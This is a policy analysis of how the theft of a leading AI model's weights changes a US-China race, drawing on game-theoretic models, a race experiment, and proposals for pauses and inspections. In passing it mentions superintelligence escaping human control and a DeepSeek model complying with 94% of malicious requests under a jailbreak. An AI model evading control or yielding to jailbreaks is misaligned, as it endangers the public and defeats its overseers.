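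In some patent-race models from the 1980s, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, a firm that is far enough behind may give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100, staying in the race costs 15, and a distant follower has a 10% chance of winning. The follower expects to lose 5 by competing, so it drops out and the leader can take its time. If a theft raises the follower's chance to 40%, it expects to gain 25 and stays in. The theft then gives the leader a serious rival it didn't have before, which could matter more than any change a theft makes to a race that was already close.

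The effect of a theft therefore depends on who the thief is. A follower that had nearly given up may start racing again. A strong follower would have raced anyway, and the leader might then slow down if it could see what the follower was doing and believed the follower would slow down too. If the thief works in secret, the situation is closer to the pessimistic models, because the leader has to guess what the thief is doing.

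### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment with pairs of strangers, each playing a company in a technology race. The experiment has a similar structure to *To regulate or not* (2019), which Han also worked on and which models an AI race where safe development costs more and takes longer.

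In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

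A winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

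Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The researchers had predicted that people would be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They had also expected participants' general attitude to risk to affect their choices, but found no significant effect. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

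The findings about competition come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the two were about level and the participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For example, this would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. The next table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each extra step a participant was ahead. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

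| Analysis | Rounds it describes | Change in odds per step ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with the participant's first choice included | After both chose Safe | −26% | 0.048 |
| Detailed, without the first choice | After both chose Safe | −21% | 0.113 |
| Another statistical method, planned in advance | After both chose Safe | −25% | 0.064 |
| Simple, with the first choice included | All | +7% | Above 0.1 |
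| Simple, without the first choice | All | +11% | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but only one of the three estimates is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and barely so. Across all rounds, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected, since it was the faster option. It would overstate these results to say that falling behind drives unsafe development, though Fernández Domingos and Han describe the analysis as exploratory.

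If the 26% figure is right, and two level players would each choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe round, then a player one step behind would choose it about 57% of the time and a player one step ahead about 43%. If a theft put them level, both would choose it 50% of the time. The thief would become more careful and the leader less careful by about the same amount, so the average would stay the same.

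However, the average may be the wrong measure, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner's safety determines whether there is a disaster. A leader with more chips will probably win even after its model is stolen, so the reduction in its margin would matter more than the reduction in the thief's desperation. If the thief were likely to win, the opposite would be true. A leader that has just been robbed may also react more strongly than a player who has been level all along, but the experiment did not test this.

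The finding about the rival's previous move may be more useful to a government deciding how to respond. If it also applies to states, visible corner-cutting by either side after a theft would encourage the other to do the same. A leader that showed restraint towards the thief could still provoke it to cut corners by visibly rushing the next model. But the experiment was very different from a race between governments. The players stood to gain a few pounds, 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and the risk fell only on the winner. With AI, a disaster could also harm the loser and everyone else, which might make each side more careful or might encourage it to leave caution to others.

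### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a thief with a lasting shortage of chips. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms have the same top speed, so a follower that catches up can stay level indefinitely. A thief short of chips would fall behind again, as in the earlier recovery estimates, so the models probably overstate the pressure it would put on the leader.

Domestic competitors can make a theft matter less than the two-player versions imply. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest rival. If an American competitor is only 0.05 behind, a theft that brings a Chinese company to within 0.1 leaves the leader's safety unchanged. A company that is only weeks ahead of its domestic competitors therefore has very little lead to lose from a foreign theft.

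After a theft, a leader has to divide its money and staff between faster research and better security, but players in these models can choose only between speed and safety work. The models also don't allow for a second theft. A leader that expects its next AI system to be stolen too may see little point in rushing to build it, or may rush to use it before the thief does.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable AI in existence, so a stolen copy of it adds no danger. In reality, the thief may be less careful with its copy or use it for attacks. A leader might therefore have good reason to spend more on defence after a theft even if its chance of winning the race hadn't changed.

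Finally, the players in these models always learn sooner or later where they stand. A real leader feels no extra pressure until it discovers the theft, and until then only the thief knows how close the race has become.

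## Slowing down or negotiating instead of racing

A leader that discovers a theft can choose not to race. It can accept the loss and keep its next model on the old schedule, slow down by itself, or try to agree on a slower pace with the thief. Most arguments about this choice come from philosophers, economists and AI companies, and they rest on reasoning and invented numbers because nobody has been able to study a real case.

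### The argument that racing doesn't pay

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against the interests even of the country most likely to win. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They attribute four assumptions to supporters of racing:

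- Developers could build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all of this and argue that racing is still more dangerous than its supporters admit. Besides the danger of an AI escaping control, there are others, for example that a rival might start a war to avoid being dominated. Technical safety research can't prevent that. Treaties and laws might, but they take time. Safety tests also lose much of their value in a race, because a developer that can't stop without falling behind gains little from learning that its model is unsafe.

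They then question whether being first would give a country a decisive advantage, since it might have to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals. Theft makes a lead of that size hard to keep. They put AI companies at security levels 2 to 3, which wouldn't stop a capable state, and think a company is very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A competent rival can therefore keep catching up by stealing the leader's model weights, and might also sabotage its data centres.

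The next table shows how these arguments change a country's payoffs. Only the order of the numbers within each column is meant to matter.

| Who races | Supporters' view | With the dangers added | With doubts about a decisive advantage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of racing think a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum correctly conclude from the right-hand column that this is no longer true, but the column supports restraint less than they suggest. Racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country that can't influence its rival should still race if there is any chance that the rival will.

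Their case therefore depends on the claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. If we take the numbers literally, restraint is worthwhile when it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. That is a large effect to expect from setting an example, which is why they also recommend treaties, inspections and perhaps deterrence.

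Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from the belief, held by supporters of racing, that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be decisive. If so, they argue, a race invites war between great powers and a loss of control over the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, summarizes Katzke and Futerman as seeing the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back than race alone, provided it can trust the other to hold back too.

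### Which premises a theft strengthens

A theft is good evidence that leads are hard to keep. Suppose the theft convinces the leader that the thief would steal most of any new lead, so racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3. The right-hand column then becomes a trust dilemma, and the leader should hold back if it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to race.

But the theft is also evidence that the rival is racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI was under way, pointing to low government investment and the many developers that published their weights. In October 2026 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A leader might find this harder to believe of a state that had just stolen its best model. If the theft raised the leader's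 estimate of the probability that the rival would race, from 30% to 60%, the leader would do better to race, even though the theft had also made it less valuable to be the only one racing.

The case against racing is weaker if the leader can secure its next model, because the theft is then weak evidence about how long the next lead would last. The case is therefore strongest in the first months after the theft, when the leader has only quick security measures in place and the thief could easily steal again.

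The theft may also reduce the danger of war for a while. A country that fears being left behind has a reason to sabotage its rival, and a thief that has just caught up has less to fear. That fear would return if the leader raced ahead again.

### The case for a large lead

Supporters of a large American lead also make a safety argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay published in May, favours a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It warns that in a close race companies would release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

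*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies this reasoning to theft. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, and one of one to two months would leave none. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models cause very rapid progress. China could then start the same process at once, and the United States would have to race through it, running enormous risks even if it stayed narrowly ahead.

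A thief's poor safety practices would strengthen this case. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. If the developer that finishes first determines how safe the result is, a careful leader doesn't make anyone safer by letting such a thief win.

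Anthropic has a commercial interest in the chip controls and anti-distillation measures it recommends, since they would hold back its competitors. Its essay also doesn't discuss stolen weights. But its argument is partly compatible with the philosophers', because both sides consider a close race dangerous, and a country can widen its lead by slowing its rival instead of cutting its own safety work.

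Racing may be unable to produce a lead as large as Anthropic wants. In the earlier worked example, diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month. At constant speeds, the calendar lag can never exceed 1/0.106, or about 9.4 months, however fast the leader goes, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to learn. If the leader keeps its old pace and halves diffusion, the lag reaches 12 months about two years after the theft. This calculation uses Gan's follower equation but isn't one of Gan's results. It suggests that a leader that wants a long lead for safety should put its effort into hardening.

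A leader also might not use a large lead to negotiate. The lead gives it something to offer but reduces its need for a deal. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the American lead grows, but the leading company still doesn't slow down. The follower may also refuse a deal, since a pause would prolong its inferior position.

### Slowing down alone

How a leader slows down matters a great deal if its rival keeps racing. Gan estimates the probability of a global catastrophe under several policies, with the follower six months behind and the pessimistic starting assumptions described earlier.

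| Leader's policy while the follower races | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| A 12-month pause at the start, spent on safety research | 29% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% |
| 0.85% for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 67% |
| A ceiling on the risk in any one month | 97% |

A monthly ceiling does worse than no slowdown at all because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. These results assume that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the 12-month pause still leaves a 94% probability of catastrophe.

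The table describes a leader that still has its lead. After a complete theft, the leader would fall behind if it paused, but it could still slow down, so a slow, steady pace with more safety research would suit it better.

### How a smaller gap affects a mutual pause

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose once between racing and pausing. If a country that races wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which harms both countries. The model expresses this harm as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the loser gets nothing and there is little technical uncertainty, a country will join a rival's pause when

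harm ≥ 5.18 × (its chance of losing if both choose the same policy) − 1

A country that would probably lose the race has more to gain by sprinting while the other waits, so the follower is usually the obstacle to slowing down. A country must fear losing control much more if it is to pause while its rival races, and for that case the formula uses 19.7 instead of 5.18.

A theft lowers the leader's chance of winning and raises the follower's. The next table applies the formulas to three cases.

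| Harm from losing control | Leader has an 88% chance of winning | Leader has a 73% chance | Both have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race | Both pause or both race |
| 3 | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 5 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause or both race |

Where the table gives two outcomes, each country will pause if it expects the other to, so the result depends on trust. The middle column is probably the most realistic description of the position after a theft, because the gap in this model also includes computing power and economic strength, which a theft doesn't change. If the harm is 2, the theft starts a race, because the leader no longer feels safe pausing alone. If the harm is 3, the theft makes a mutual pause possible, because the follower has less to gain from cheating, but the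 leader would have to trust the country that stole from it. The model comes from a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and it includes no inspections that could replace trust.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan's agreement game includes inspections. Two countries, such as the United States and China, have stopped capability research but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume capability research. Gan gives each country the same invented payoffs: 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race.

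Monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month and costs each country 27m. A country that detects cheating in time restarts its own research, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The time available for this is the response window, w. When the follower cheats, the window is its catch-up time. The cheater escapes detection with probability e^(−mw), so complying is at least as good as cheating if

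2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. Each country will pay for monitoring only if the agreement still beats a race:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so m ≤ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. In other words, the pause lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

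At the start the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the agreement works. Monitoring needs only a 32% chance of detecting cheating to deter a government that weighs its payoffs, though most secret advances would still go undetected. The catch-up time then shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. It is 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. At month 18.9 it falls below 6.89 months, and the agreement is no longer worth its cost. The pause can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't start if monitoring costs twice as much.

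A rival with as many chips as the leader is much harder to deter. If it is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A theft, by contrast, narrows the capability gap without giving the thief any chips. The theft rows below and the half-cost figure for a rival with equal chips come from applying Gan's equations and aren't Gan's own results.

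| Follower at the start of the pause | Catch-up time | Pause lasts until | With monitoring at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, few chips | 12 months | Month 18.9 | Month 31.8 |
| Theft has halved the capability gap | 8.5 months | About month 6 | About month 24 |
| Six months behind, as many chips as the leader | 4.4 months | Can't start | About month 5 |
| Theft has closed the gap | 0 | Can't start | Can't start |

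A theft that closes half the gap shortens the pause by about a year, although cheaper monitoring would more than make up for that. If the theft closes the whole gap, any secret progress puts the thief ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can deter the thief.

That last result assumes that any lead is decisive, which is doubtful for a thief short of chips. If the thief needed a lead equal to 12 months of the leader's full-speed progress, building it would take about 37 months, longer than the 36-month pause in Gan's example. A thief with an eighth of the leader's computing power would need about 23 months. The leader could build the same lead in 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, and in less time if it started later. If a lead of this size is needed, the pause could last to about month 12, and the leader is the more dangerous cheater, so the thief would have more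 reason than the leader to demand inspections.

The dates also depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the higher ones from the paper's scenario, racing becomes so dangerous at first that neither side would believe a threat to resume racing. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. An agreement can last longer if it also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the main example, this extends the pause to month 25.5.

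Gan includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the risk that it reveals secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. This problem would be acute after a theft, because the leader would be asked to let the thief's inspectors into its data centres while it was trying to secure them against the thief.

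### Plan A and the diplomacy of 2026

The most detailed proposal for a negotiated slowdown is Plan A, set out in *AI 2040* by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In Gan's outline, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only at audited sites. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that frees each country from worrying that the other is cutting corners.

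Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than the pauses in Gan's main example, but the plan addresses the growth in chips that shortens those pauses. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, computing power built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. Each country might control kill switches in the other's data centres, or both might build in third countries, where a rival could destroy the buildings without starting a world war. By the summary's estimates, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

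These safeguards control chips rather than model files, so a kill switch can't erase a stolen copy that the thief keeps elsewhere. Open research would leave fewer secret methods to steal, but the weights would still need strong protection. This is particularly true during the pause, when a theft could close a gap that both countries expected to stay fixed. But the thief would still need enough hidden chips to use its copy, and AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of succeeding in its scenario. One reader of its blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the covert project failed.

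Political support may be a bigger obstacle than verification. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose limits on the size of training runs, tracking of chips and bans on some research. They believe this would work technically if countries adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

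In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on pace, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators by itself, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such coordination could relieve a robbed company of pressure from its American competitors, but it wouldn't bind a foreign thief. Amodei's proposal also fits with Anthropic's wish for a long lead, which would give American companies time to slow down, but a theft would take away much of that time.

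Later that month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, according to Reuters. The victim of a theft could use such a channel to complain privately or propose a pause. The victim would still have to negotiate the inspections from the beginning. In Gan's example, a leader that has lost half its lead could sustain a pause for only about six months.
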